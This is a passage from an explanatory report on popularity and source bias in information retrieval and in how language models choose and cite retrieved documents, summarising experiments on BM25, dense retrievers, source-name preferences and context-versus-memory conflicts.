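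Here *m* is the score predicted for a document before the search, and m̄ is the average prediction for all *N* documents in the pool. *Y* is the actual score of a document the agent read, *p* is the probability that the agent would choose it, and *s* is the probability that the search would last that long. *K* is the maximum number of rounds, and the sum covers the documents the agent read.

In a pool of 20, a document with a 1-in-20 chance of selection has *p* = 0.05, so its correction has a weight of 1 in a search of fixed length. If the agent was four times as likely to choose it, the weight falls to a quarter. Because a few documents can give an erratic result, the published method moves the estimate partway back towards the average prediction.

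For the public agent, this reduced the average error from 0.573 to 0.229. Most of the improvement came from the predictions, which had an error of 0.240 before the audit used anything the agent had read. On 200 medical review questions, where the predictions alone did worse than a simple average of what the agents had read, the full method reduced the error from 0.174 to 0.158.

The audit measures the direction of evidence, not its popularity. An agent that read only famous papers could pass if those papers were as divided as the rest of the pool. In principle, researchers could replace each direction score with a measure of popularity, such as a citation count scaled to a fixed range, and test whether an agent favors the better-known papers in the pool. They would need a defined pool of documents and a record of the agent's selection probabilities, so they couldn't run this audit from a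 chatbot's finished answer alone.

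## How retrieval systems rank familiar and obscure material

Fame can affect how a retriever ranks documents even when the query names no famous source. The effect differs between dense and lexical retrievers because only dense retrievers are built from language models.

### How a retriever scores a document

BM25, the standard lexical retriever, gives a document points for each query word it contains and adds them up:

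score = Σ IDF × *f* × (*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k* × (1 − *b* + *b* × *L*/*A*))

The sum runs over the words in the query. Here *f* is the number of times a word occurs in the document, *L* is the document's length and *A* is the average length in the collection. The constants *k* and *b*, often about 1.2 and 0.75, control how much repetition and length matter. IDF is the weight of the word, which depends on how many of the *N* documents in the collection contain it (*n*):

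IDF = ln(1 + (*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5))

Suppose that in a collection of a million papers, 50,000 contain "dating" and 100 contain "Rhizocarpon", the lichen genus that researchers most often use to date moraines. "Dating" then has a weight of 3.0 and "Rhizocarpon" a weight of 9.2, so a match on the rare word counts about three times as much. Repetition has less effect, since ten occurrences of a word in a document of average length add only about twice as much to the score as one.

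BM25 gives more weight to rare words. It calculates scores from the collection it searches, so the number of times a name appeared in a language model's training data doesn't affect them. For a query about *Rhizocarpon*, a recalibration that discusses the genus throughout would probably outrank a famous review with three paragraphs on lichens. But BM25 misses synonyms and related words, so a paper that uses only "lichenometry" gets no credit for the query word "lichen".

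A dense retriever turns the query and each document into a vector, a list of several hundred or more numbers, and typically scores the pair by their dot product:

score = *q* · *d* = *q*₁*d*₁ + *q*₂*d*₂ + *q*₃*d*₃ + …

The software that produces these vectors usually starts as a general language model, such as Google's BERT. Developers then train it on questions paired with passages that do and don't answer them, so that the right pairs score higher. Because "lichenometry" and "lichen dating" appear in similar contexts in the base model's training text, the model can give them similar vectors.

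Dense retrievers also inherit gaps from the base model. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the dense retriever Contriever, given a question about where Pope John XIX was born, ranked a page about John X of Antioch first. The researchers explain that such names are rare in the training data, so dense retrievers mainly match the common word "John".

### Rare names and shared names

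*Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) compared BM25 with DPR, an influential dense retriever built on BERT. A search counted as successful if the answer appeared in the first 20 Wikipedia passages. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, DPR succeeded 80.1% of the time and BM25 64.4%. The researchers then wrote EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about 24 kinds of fact, such as "Where was Arve Furset born?" On these, DPR's success rate fell to 49.7%, while BM25 reached 72.0%. On the birthplace questions, DPR succeeded 25.4% of the time and BM25 75.3%.

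DPR did well on subjects with the most incoming Wikipedia links but quickly got worse as the number of links fell. BM25's performance varied less.

Rarity was only part of the problem. After further training on up to 8,000 birthplace questions, DPR answered 73.9% of such questions successfully, although the training facts shared no words with those in the test. It could handle unfamiliar names once it had seen that type of question. Nearly all of this gain came from changing how DPR encoded passages. Changing only how it encoded questions raised the rate to 45.4%. To fix the problem, the operator of a search system therefore has to encode the whole collection again.

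A different problem arises when a famous and an obscure subject share a name. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (Chen, Gudipati and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Abe Lincoln, the name of both a US president and a jazz trombonist. For a question about what instrument Abe Lincoln plays, the retriever BLINK ranked the president's page first and the trombonist's sixth.

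The team built about 79,000 such queries and used Wikipedia page views to decide which subject was the famous one. These are the percentages of questions about people for which each retriever ranked the right page first:

| Retriever | Most famous person with the name | Others with the name |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (lexical) | 28.2 | 7.3 |
| DPR (dense) | 19.6 | 7.9 |
| BLINK (matches names to Wikipedia entries) | 40.5 | 24.6 |
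| Bootleg (matches names to Wikipedia entries) | 77.1 | 59.1 |

The lexical retriever had the largest relative gap, so a retriever can have popularity bias even without a base model. Chen and colleagues suggest that this happens because famous people have longer pages, in which the query words occur more often. BM25 corrects for length and might do better than the older TF-IDF, but the team didn't test BM25. The questions were specific enough for people to identify the right page. In a small trial, people choosing among three pages picked the right one at least 98% of the time.

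Dense retrievers have improved since 2021. Zhang and colleagues tested several newer ones on two sets of questions, counting a success if the answer appeared in the first ten passages. They call a subject long-tail if it has a frequency of 10 to 100 and frequent if it has one above 10,000:

| Retriever | PopQA, long-tail | PopQA, frequent | EntityQuestions, long-tail | EntityQuestions, frequent |
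|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 62.6% | 53.8% | 48.3% | 55.0% |
| Contriever | 52.3% | 80.0% | 42.9% | 57.3% |
| Gemma | 53.8% | 88.7% | 49.3% | 70.5% |
| NV-Embed | 55.0% | 89.9% | 48.4% | 71.5% |

According to the paper, BM25 beats all the dense retrievers on long-tail questions. That is true on PopQA, but on EntityQuestions Gemma and NV-Embed did about as well as BM25. Whether these two still have a popularity bias depends on the baseline. They show little or none when compared with BM25 on rare subjects, but their own scores are more than 20 points lower on rare subjects than on frequent ones, while BM25's are about 7 points lower.

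### Searching for an expected answer

Those tests varied how well known the question's subject was. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) varied the answer in the passage instead. It found that dense retrievers favour passages containing the answer the model expects, even though the query doesn't mention it. If the same thing happens with papers, a retriever given a query about lichen dating could favour passages that mention the famous review.

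One of their questions asks for the country of citizenship of Mukul Roy. The recorded answer is India, and the team chose Bulgaria as an alternative of the same type. To measure what the model expected, they gave it the words "Mukul Roy is a citizen of" and compared the probabilities of the two possible endings:

*x* = ln *p*(India) − ln *p*(Bulgaria)

If India had a probability of 0.4 and Bulgaria 0.004, *x* would be ln 100, or about 4.6. The team then compared two pairs of short passages. The first pair was "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" and the same sentence with Bulgaria. Both state the right kind of fact, so any difference in score must come from the country. The second pair was the Bulgaria sentence and "Mukul Roy died in India", which contains the expected country but doesn't address the question.

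A toy version shows how the ranking can change. Suppose vectors had just four numbers, standing for Mukul Roy, citizenship, India and Bulgaria. (Real vectors are much longer, and their numbers have no such labels.) A model that weakly expects India might encode the query as (1, 0.6, 0.3, 0), and one that strongly expects it as (1, 0.6, 0.8, 0). The dot products are:

| Passage | Passage vector | Score, weak expectation | Score, strong expectation |
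|---|---|---|---|
| Has citizenship in India | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| Has citizenship in Bulgaria | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Died in India | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 1.3 | 1.8 |

The India citizenship passage ranks first either way, but the strong expectation moves the passage about his death above the other citizenship passage. BM25 would give the two citizenship passages identical scores, because they have the same length and the query contains neither country's name.

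The team ran both comparisons on 1,000 facts for each of eight dense retrievers. The table shows the correlation between *x* and the difference in retrieval scores, and how often the passage with the expected answer won:

| Retriever | Same relation: correlation | Expected answer won | Different relation: correlation | Expected answer won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 0.21 | 62.5% | 0.19 | 36.6% |
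| Spider | 0.29 | 66.9% | 0.22 | 40.6% |
| Spider-NQ | 0.41 | 75.0% | 0.30 | 42.5% |
| Spider-Trivia | 0.48 | 75.5% | 0.26 | 39.8% |
| Contriever | 0.29 | 72.3% | 0.13 | 38.2% |
| E5-large | 0.45 | 91.5% | 0.30 | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.52 | 90.9% | 0.28 | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.47 | 94.6% | 0.29 | 65.0% |

The expected answer would win 50% of the first comparisons if the answer had no effect, and none of the second if the retriever always ranked the right relation first. Every correlation is positive, but the strength of the expectation accounts for only 4–27% of the variation in the first comparison and 2–9% in the second. The correlations stayed positive when the team measured that strength in the original language models, before any retrieval training, which fits the idea that retrievers inherit these expectations.

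The second comparison is very strict. For questions about who manufactured a product, the competing sentence might say that the expected company owns it. That could be more useful to a reader than a sentence naming the wrong manufacturer. DPR ranked the competing sentence higher for every manufacturer question but for only 0.9% of native-language questions, so the overall rates depend heavily on the mix of questions.

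In the first comparison, favouring the expected answer usually means favouring the true one. The preference is more of a problem when a question has several right answers or when the answer has changed since training. Avigad and colleagues tested the first of these cases using QAMPARI, a set of questions that each have many correct answers. For each retriever, they chose questions with one correct answer among the model's five most likely and others ranked below twentieth. They then searched a large text collection and looked at the first 100 passages. Every retriever they evaluated tended to rank evidence for the familiar answer higher.

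This is the closest of their tests to popularity bias in practice, but the result has another possible explanation. The collection may contain more or clearer passages about familiar answers, and any retriever would then find them sooner. Running BM25 on the same questions would help separate the two explanations, but all eight retrievers were dense.

The main experiment also has several limits:

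- The passages were single sentences made from templates, whereas real documents are longer and mention many names.
- Each answer had to be a single token, which rules out most paper titles.
- The team kept only facts for which the model gave the recorded answer a higher probability than the alternative. This left out between 16% and 41% of the candidates, depending on the retriever.

The last choice probably raises the percentages in the table, and the team warns against applying them to questions in general. It may also lower the correlations by narrowing the range.

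### Preferences learned from relevance labels

A dense retriever can also learn a bias from its training examples. Annotators can judge only a small part of a large collection. If the documents they mark as relevant share another feature, the retriever may learn to favour that feature whatever the query. Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik (2026) call this a relevance prior in *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?*

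They first planted a bias in the training data. They took 1,000 questions with relevant documents from online forums and added about 200,000 other documents of similar length and topic. In one version, they put the marker "[X]" at the start of 90% of the relevant documents and 10% of the others. In a second, all the relevant documents and none of the others had it, and in a third, the split was even. They trained two small dense retrievers on each version, then tested them on new questions for which exactly half the relevant documents had the marker.

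To measure the effect, the team calculated how easily each retriever found each document:

findability = (1/*n*) Σ 1/rank

The sum covers the *n* questions for which the document is relevant, and any rank beyond 100 adds zero. A document relevant to two questions that ranks first for one and fourth for the other scores (1 + 0.25)/2, or 0.625.

Retrievers trained on the skewed versions were worse at finding relevant documents that lacked the marker, and the gap grew with the skew. Retrievers trained on the even split showed no such gap, and neither did BM25. Because the team controlled the marker, this is good evidence that skewed labels can cause a retriever to rank equally relevant documents differently.

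The team then looked for priors in three large dense retrievers, BGE, NV-Embed and GTE. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from a document's vector alone, whether annotators had marked it as relevant to anything. Tested on new documents, the classifier scored a relevant document higher than an unjudged one about 93% of the time on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and 76% on Natural Questions, compared with 50% for guessing.

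On most datasets, all three retrievers found relevant documents more easily when the classifier gave them high scores. BM25 showed no consistent pattern.

Popularity can affect which documents are labeled relevant. FEVER draws its claims from heavily visited Wikipedia articles, so its relevant documents tend to be thorough summaries of mainstream subjects, while the unjudged ones tend to be short entries on niche subjects. In Natural Questions, the difference between relevant and unjudged passages depends more on where a passage appears in an article, since introductions answer simple questions better than fragments from the middle.

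Documents that are longer or contain more names might be easier to find for those reasons alone, so the team matched 1,000 high-scoring Wikipedia paragraphs with low-scoring ones on ten features, including length, vocabulary and density of names. One pair matched an entry on the National Railway Museum in York with one on a historic commercial building in New Providence, Iowa. A language model wrote four queries for each paragraph. The dense retrievers found the high-scoring paragraphs substantially more easily than the low-scoring ones, while the gap was much smaller for BM25.

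The queries may not have been equally helpful, though. In the York pair, one query names the museum, but none of the queries for the Iowa building gives its name. Including the name would help any retriever find the museum, which may partly explain why BM25 also had a gap. Valentini and colleagues describe their results on real collections as an association and don't claim to have shown that the priors cause the gap.

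The evidence is also weakest for the kind of search in the lichen example. On SciFact and NFCorpus, which cover scientific claims and medical information, the classifier did no better than chance. Among scientific abstracts, it tended to score clinical or behavioural studies higher than technical and mathematical ones. But the difference between high- and low-scoring abstracts was subtle. Another language model, given only a description of it, sorted new abstracts correctly just 59% of the time.

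Some other tendencies of dense retrievers could help an obscure specialist paper. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) found that these retrievers favour short documents, matches near the beginning and repeated names. A short paper entirely about lichens has all of these features, while the famous review discusses lichens only briefly. These preferences can also mislead retrievers. When the team made a decoy that combined several of the favoured features but lacked the answer, even the best retrievers chose the document with the answer less than 10% of the time.

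Search engines can also favour popular pages by design, since engineers have long used links and citations to rank results. These experiments therefore can't predict which websites commercial AI search products will cite.

### Making obscure material easier to find

Retrieval is still one of the best remedies for gaps in a model's memory, as Kandpal and colleagues found with rare facts. Researchers have tried to improve it for rare subjects by training the retriever further, giving it extra information about names, or combining it with BM25. The table shows how often each retriever found the answer before and after the change:

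| Change | Test | Before | After | BM25 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training Contriever on less popular subjects | PopQA, long-tail, first 10 passages | 52.3% | 74.5% | 62.6% |
| Adding knowledge of names to a BERT-based DPR | EntityQuestions, first 20 | 56.8% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Adding knowledge of names to bge-base | EntityQuestions, first 20 | 71.0% | 76.8% | 71.2% |
| Adding BM25 scores to DPR | EntityQuestions, first 20 | 56.6% | 73.3% | 70.8% |

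Zhang and colleagues generated training questions from facts about less popular subjects. They kept only questions that a second model could reconstruct from Contriever's vectors, on the theory that these would be easier to learn. Training on the same amount of unfiltered data reached 66.8%. Retraining the retriever also improved the answers. GPT-3.5 answered 41.4% of the long-tail questions correctly with passages from the retrained retriever, up from 29.7% with the original.

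The gain may be smaller on questions that real users write. The training questions came from templates much like those behind the test, and Sciavolino and colleagues had shown that training on a type of question helps a great deal by itself. Such training can also worsen results on other questions. In their study, the training that nearly tripled DPR's success on birthplace questions lowered its success on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8%. Zhang and colleagues' retriever did slightly better than the original on PopQA's frequent subjects, but they didn't test it on Natural Questions.

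Yamada, Ri and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Injection of Entity Knowledge into Dense Retrievers*, gave the retriever a vector for each of 7.2 million Wikipedia subjects. When a query or passage mentions one of these subjects, an added layer mixes that subject's vector into the text's vector. Developers can add new subjects without retraining the retriever. The gains were much larger on EntityQuestions than on ordinary questions such as those in Natural Questions, where bge-base's success rate barely changed, from 82.3% to 82.4%.

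Another approach changes the documents instead of the retriever. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) trained software to predict which names a retriever would have trouble finding. For each of those names, they added copies of the document with an introductory paragraph from Wikipedia attached. This raised nDCG@10, which scores the ordering of the first ten results out of 100, by an average of 4.5 points across eight retrievers and three benchmarks. The study measured how hard names were to find, not how popular they were, so it doesn't show that obscure names benefited most.

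Both methods depend on Wikipedia. They could help with a lichen species that has its own article, but probably not with the recalibration, since few papers have Wikipedia articles about them.

Combining dense and lexical scores avoids that dependence. The simplest version adds them, with a weight μ that engineers tune on sample questions:

combined score = dense score + μ × lexical score

This produced the last result in the table, from *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (Chen, Lakhotia and colleagues, 2021). The team also trained a second dense model to imitate BM25, and the combination of that model with DPR reached 73.6%. Dense retrievers can therefore learn to match rare words, even though their usual training doesn't teach this well. *A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever* (2021) found that combined DPR and BM25 rankings beat BM25 alone in every setting it tested, and that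 DPR's original paper had understated the benefit.

Combined ranking still depends on the query's wording. The query "important papers on lichen dating" contains no word that would favour the recalibration over the review. Adding "Rhizocarpon" or the name of the user's valley would give the lexical part a rare word to match.

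## How models choose among the sources they have retrieved

If a search retrieves the famous lichen review, the recalibration and several other relevant documents, the model still has to choose which to rely on and which to cite. The sites agents cite tend to be more popular than the ones they retrieve, but pages on popular sites may also be better. To separate the effects of popularity and quality, researchers keep a document's substance the same and change its label, layout or position.

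### Identical content under different names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models from six developers, none of them a frontier model. In the main test, called the indirect test, each model chose between two items with the same substance but different source names. For research papers, the team had ChatGPT write two paraphrases of a real preprint's title and abstract, then attached a different journal or conference to each. They built similar pairs for news stories and products. In the direct test, the model saw only the names of two sources and said which was better.

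Every source met every other source equally often, so its score is the percentage of comparisons it won. If only content mattered, each source would score about 50% in the indirect test. The table gives the standard deviation of the scores in percentage points, so higher numbers mean stronger preferences:

| Model | News outlets, direct | News outlets, indirect | Journals and conferences, direct | Journals and conferences, indirect |
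|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 29.0 | 18.1 | 29.5 | 13.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 29.2 | 21.0 | 23.6 | 15.0 |
| Phi-4 (14.7 billion parameters) | 29.2 | 19.6 | 29.3 | 14.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 28.4 | 19.0 | 23.1 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 6.7 | 10.7 | 4.0 | 5.8 |

If a model always ranked the 50 journals and conferences in the same order, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 29.5. GPT-4.1 Mini came very close to that when asked directly, but the standard deviation was only half as large when it chose between papers. Which journals a model says it trusts is therefore a poor guide to how it will choose papers. The order of the sources also differed between the two tests, much more for some models than for others.

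Models with strong preferences mostly agreed with each other, so if one model passes over a source, another probably will too. The team measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Two models that agree on 80% of pairs have a tau of 0.6.

The preferences also depended on the subject. When the task was to recommend seminar readings, the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons for health papers but only 19% for computer vision papers. Best Buy, an electronics retailer, won 97% for electronics and 51% for groceries. Fame alone therefore doesn't explain the models' choices. Some choices were still odd, such as ranking *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist machine translation conference for papers on computational linguistics.

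Khan and colleagues also checked whether training frequency could explain the news rankings. In ten public text collections, they counted documents that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News had a high count but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had low counts but ranked high. The test covers only one phrase, and the models' training data are private, but the result suggests that how training text describes a source matters as well as how often it mentions the source.

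### News articles and Amazon sellers

In the first of two case studies that used real material, each model acted as a news editor and chose among three articles about the same event, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The articles covered 3,855 events and came from AllSides, a site that collects such sets.

Most of the larger models chose left-leaning and centrist outlets more often when they could see the outlets' names than when they couldn't. When the team swapped the names, the models' choices largely followed the names. A right-leaning article did better under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. The models therefore seem less opposed to right-leaning articles than a test with visible names would suggest.

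One version of the prompt included an instruction not to be swayed by preconceived notions about news sources. The instruction made little difference, and sometimes increased the models' preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets.

In the second case study, the models chose between sellers offering the same product on Amazon, and here instructions did work. GPT-4.1 Nano picked the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time with no guidance and 70% when told to focus on price, while its picks of the fastest seller rose from 53.9% to 69.3% when it was told to focus on delivery. The models also gave more weight to price and ratings than Amazon's algorithm for choosing a default seller does, which strongly favours products that Amazon sells or ships.

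Khan and colleagues explain the difference by noting that one instruction asks the model to ignore a preference, while the other gives it a goal. The Amazon prompts also listed each seller's price and delivery time, so the model could check them, but it still did not choose the cheapest seller in 30% of cases. Most of the sellers were little known, so this case study shows more about how to steer a model than about how it treats well-known names.

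### Choosing a worse item from a preferred source

In a real search, different sources rarely offer identical items. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) therefore let 12 mostly newer models run their own web searches in response to 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers. Another model, which could not see the sources, judged which of the user's requirements each result met. The team compared results that met the same requirements and rotated each list so that every result appeared in every position.

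All 12 models preferred some sources and avoided others in each domain. Fame alone doesn't explain these preferences, since all of them preferred Walmart but only two preferred Target, another large general retailer. Ten preferred Booking.com, while half the models avoided Expedia.

The team then looked at pairs where one result met one requirement fewer than the other and the model selected only one of them. The typical model chose the worse result 68% of the time when it came from a preferred source and the better one came from an avoided source. The figure was 2% when the sources were reversed and 19% when both were neutral.

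The 68% probably overstates the effect of the name. Song and colleagues used the same runs to identify the preferred sources. If a site's search snippets read better in ways the requirements don't capture, the site would count as preferred and would also win these comparisons. Hiding the names and web addresses lowered the scores of preferred sources by 5.8 percentage points and raised those of avoided ones by 5.9. Among the most common sources with a clear preference either way, the median scores were +15 for preferred sources and −18 for avoided ones. The two sets of figures cover different groups of sources, but they suggest that much of the preference comes from something other than the name.

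Swapping the source labels while keeping the text unchanged better isolates the effect of the source's name. In the paper searches, models selected a result 9 to 21 percentage points more often when it was labeled with a preferred source than with an avoided one, depending on the model. The range was 19 to 65 points for products and 2.5 to 24 for hotels.

### When reputation is evidence of quality

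Preferring a well-regarded source can be sensible. Suppose 90% of one journal's papers hold up and 70% of another's do. If two abstracts look equally convincing, the first journal's paper is more likely to hold up, because an abstract shows little of how carefully the authors worked. A news story likewise doesn't show whether the reporter checked the quotes. Song and colleagues found that sources whose results met users' requirements well tended to have higher preference scores, so the preferences reflect some real differences between sources.

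The identical-content tests therefore show that source names affect a model's choice, but they don't show that using the names is a mistake. In their prompts, Khan and colleagues also asked about journalistic standards and reliability, which encourages a model to consider reputation. They take no position on whether the preferences are desirable.

Reputation should count for less once the model can see the relevant facts. A retailer's good name is no reason to choose a product that visibly lacks a feature the user asked for. Song and colleagues showed how training could teach models to favor a shop by name. They trained three small models to pick the product that better met a request, and put an invented shop's name on the better product 80% of the time. Afterwards, the models chose that shop 70–75% of the time even when both products met the request equally well. Although the training rewarded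 only good choices, the models had learned to use the shop's name as a shortcut for finding the better product.

The way models treat credentials is also hard to justify as careful use of evidence. When Khan and colleagues replaced outlets' names with follower counts, some models favoured higher counts and others lower ones. GPT-4.1 Mini favoured lower counts when asked directly and higher ones when choosing between stories. Models also responded differently to an outlet's age in years than to its founding date, though both give the same information. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it was identified by name, but only 53% of the time when it was identified by its handle on X.

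The h5-index was the only credential that models treated consistently, and they always favored a higher one. A journal's h5-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* of its articles from the past five years have at least *h* citations each. It measures how much people cite the journal, so a model that relies on it can add to the Matthew effect. But it describes the journal rather than the paper, so the lichen recalibration could benefit from this preference despite its dozen citations if it appeared in a famous journal.

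### When the documents disagree

A source's name may matter more when a model has to decide which document is right. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two tables with conflicting information about an invented person, place or product, and attributed each table to an invented source. They measured how much the attribution changed the probability of each answer.

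The 13 models generally favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. All 13 also tended to favour newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers. This is fairly direct evidence of a preference for popularity, because the names were invented and the models had no earlier impression of them. Khan and colleagues' results on followers were mixed. The difference may be because they tested different models, or because the models here had to settle a factual dispute.

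Repetition could reverse the ranking. When a social media user's table appeared twice, all the models favoured it over the government's table, although the second copy added no evidence. The average shift was about 30 percentage points. The shift was similar (34 points) when the two copies came from different users, but only 6 points when both users were named above a single table. So the models responded mainly to the repeated text rather than the number of sources.

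This could help a famous source even if the model ignores its name. A search on lichen dating may return the review and five pages that repeat its growth rates, but the recalibration's newer rates only once. The experiment used short tables and didn't let the models reason before answering, so the effect could be smaller in a full search agent.

### How presentation changes the citations

When several documents support the same fact, a model can cite any of them. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) studied which ones it cites. They recorded GPT-5.4 answering 129 everyday questions with web search, and found 113 pairs of documents from the same search that supported the same fact. A human reviewer who couldn't see the citations confirmed 103 of the pairs.

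For one document in each pair, another model wrote two versions with the same facts, one in continuous prose and the other with headings, short paragraphs and lists or tables. The researchers put each version back into the recorded search, changed nothing else, and had GPT-5.4 write the final answer again. They also swapped the order of the two documents.

The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.84), on a base of about 2.7. The total number of citations did not rise, and the competing document lost almost none, so the extra citations were probably taken from other sources. It was unclear whether structure made the document more likely to be cited at all (+4.5 percentage points, interval −1.4 to 10.4). Better formatting may therefore make a cited page more prominent without getting an ignored page into the answer.

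The two versions also differed in wording, so the layout may not be the cause. When the researchers kept the prose version's exact words and put each sentence on its own line, citation rates rose by 6.7 points across all the pairs, but fell in both rounds of a repeat test on a subset. Publishers therefore can't conclude that adding bullet points will get them more citations.

Moving a document above its competitor raised its chance of citation by only 7.9 percentage points, and made no difference (0.0 points) in a separate set of 56 pairs. The raw gap between ranks was much larger. GPT-5.4 cited 85.1% of the documents ranked first and 42.8% of those ranked fifth, a difference of 42.3 points. Most of that difference probably exists because search engines put more relevant pages first. Order can have larger effects while an agent is still searching, because early results influence its later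 queries.

Chance also affects which documents a model cites. When GPT-5.4 answered again from identical input, 15% of its decisions about whether to cite a document changed. An audit that collects one answer per question will count some of this random variation as preference.

### When a document contradicts what the model knows

A retrieved document can also conflict with parametric knowledge. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two measures of how the model resolves the conflict. The persuasion score of a passage *c* measures how far it moves the model's answers to a question *q*:

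persuasion(*c*) = Σ *p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) × ln[*p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) / *p*(*a* | *q*)]

The sum runs over the possible answers *a*. The term *p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) is the probability of an answer after the model reads the passage, and *p*(*a* | *q*) is its average probability over all the passages the model might read. A score of zero means that the passage made no difference. The susceptibility score belongs to the question and its subject, and is the average persuasion score weighted by how likely each passage is:

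susceptibility(*q*) = Σ *p*(*c*) × persuasion(*c*)

Suppose a question has two possible answers and two equally likely passages, one supporting each answer. For a famous subject, the model might give the first answer a probability of 90% after the supporting passage and 70% after the opposing one. The average is 80%, the persuasion scores are 0.04 and 0.03, and the susceptibility is about 0.03. For an obscure subject, the probabilities might be 90% and 10%. The average is 50%, and the susceptibility is 0.37, more than ten times as high.

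Du and colleagues tested Pythia models, whose training text is public, on 122 kinds of fact about real and invented subjects. They measured susceptibility, which is how much text in the prompt can change a model's answer about a subject. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, susceptibility was significantly lower for real subjects than for invented ones in 73 of the 122 kinds of fact with open questions, and in 61 with yes-or-no questions. Susceptibility also fell as the subject and answer appeared together more often in the training text, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). It varied widely among rare facts but was seldom high among frequent ones.

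This is probably because repetition in training concentrates probability on one answer, which a single retrieved passage then has to outweigh. For an obscure subject, no answer starts with such a high probability. The resistance to new passages protects well-known facts from false documents, but it can also preserve a well-known claim that newer research has corrected.

Current models follow a lone document much more readily than this suggests. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models a false sentence and then a question about the same fact. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the sentence at least 97% of the time overall, with almost no difference between obscure and famous facts. Fame mattered more when the model had already answered the question earlier in the conversation and then saw the false sentence. These are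 the percentages of cases in which each model switched to the false answer:

| Model | Least-viewed third of subjects | Most-viewed third |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.6 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.4 | 43.4 |

Some of this difference may come from the first answers. Without a document, the models were right only 40–62% of the time, and presumably less often on obscure subjects, which would leave them fewer correct answers to keep on those subjects. The main analysis didn't adjust for this. Like the models in the table, a search agent that drafts an answer from the famous review before it finds the recalibration may be slower to adopt the correction than if it had read the recalibration first.

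Instructions had a larger effect than fame. When told to use only the document, all five models followed the document every time. When told to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini still followed the document in 6–12% of cases, Llama in 51% and DeepSeek in 71%. Neither instruction suits every search, because the first makes models accept false documents and the second makes them reject new findings.

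The effect of fame also varies between models. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models a false capital for a country, then asked for its capital. Seventeen of the models gave the capital they remembered more often when the country was frequently mentioned, but this pattern disappeared in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. The researchers suggest that models trained on enough text may remember even rarer facts firmly. They estimated frequency from general word counts, not from the models' training data. Rewording the question changed how often a model relied on memory by up to 95 percentage points, so results from one prompt may not carry over to others.

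### Attempts to reduce source preference

The simplest remedy is to hide names and web addresses. Song and colleagues found that this weakened source preference but didn't remove it. Hiding them also removes information that may matter to the answer. The answer to a lawyer's question can depend on which court issued a ruling, and a user asking for official drug dosages needs a model that can tell which source is the regulator.

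Telling the model to ignore the source works poorly, as the news case study showed. Song and colleagues tried three other changes on pairs of products that met the same requirements but didn't show the price the user had asked about. The table shows how often each model chose the preferred source in each version, where 50% would mean no preference:

| Model | No change | Same price added to both | Told that source says nothing about price | Told that the avoided shop is usually cheap |
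|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

Adding the price helped every model, which suggests that they had partly been using the shop's reputation to estimate the price. But the price is usually missing because the search didn't return it. Telling the model that the avoided shop is cheap also helped, but the developer has to know which shop the model avoids, and the claim may be false.

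Retraining had stronger effects. Three small models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy and AliExpress 54–63% of the time when the products met the request equally well. After training on pairs in which Amazon had the better product exactly half the time, they chose Amazon 50–52% of the time. Song and colleagues didn't test whether the retrained models did worse when a shop's reputation was useful evidence.

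Schuster and colleagues instead used training to reduce the effect of repetition. They taught a 4-billion-parameter model to give the same answers whether or not a table appeared twice, and added an instruction to consider credibility. When the model chose between a government source and an unattributed table, this reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2%. It also changed the model's original preference for government sources, which fell from 29.6 points to 21.5 against an unattributed table but rose from 3.4 points to 9.1 against social media users.

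## Which websites AI search products cite

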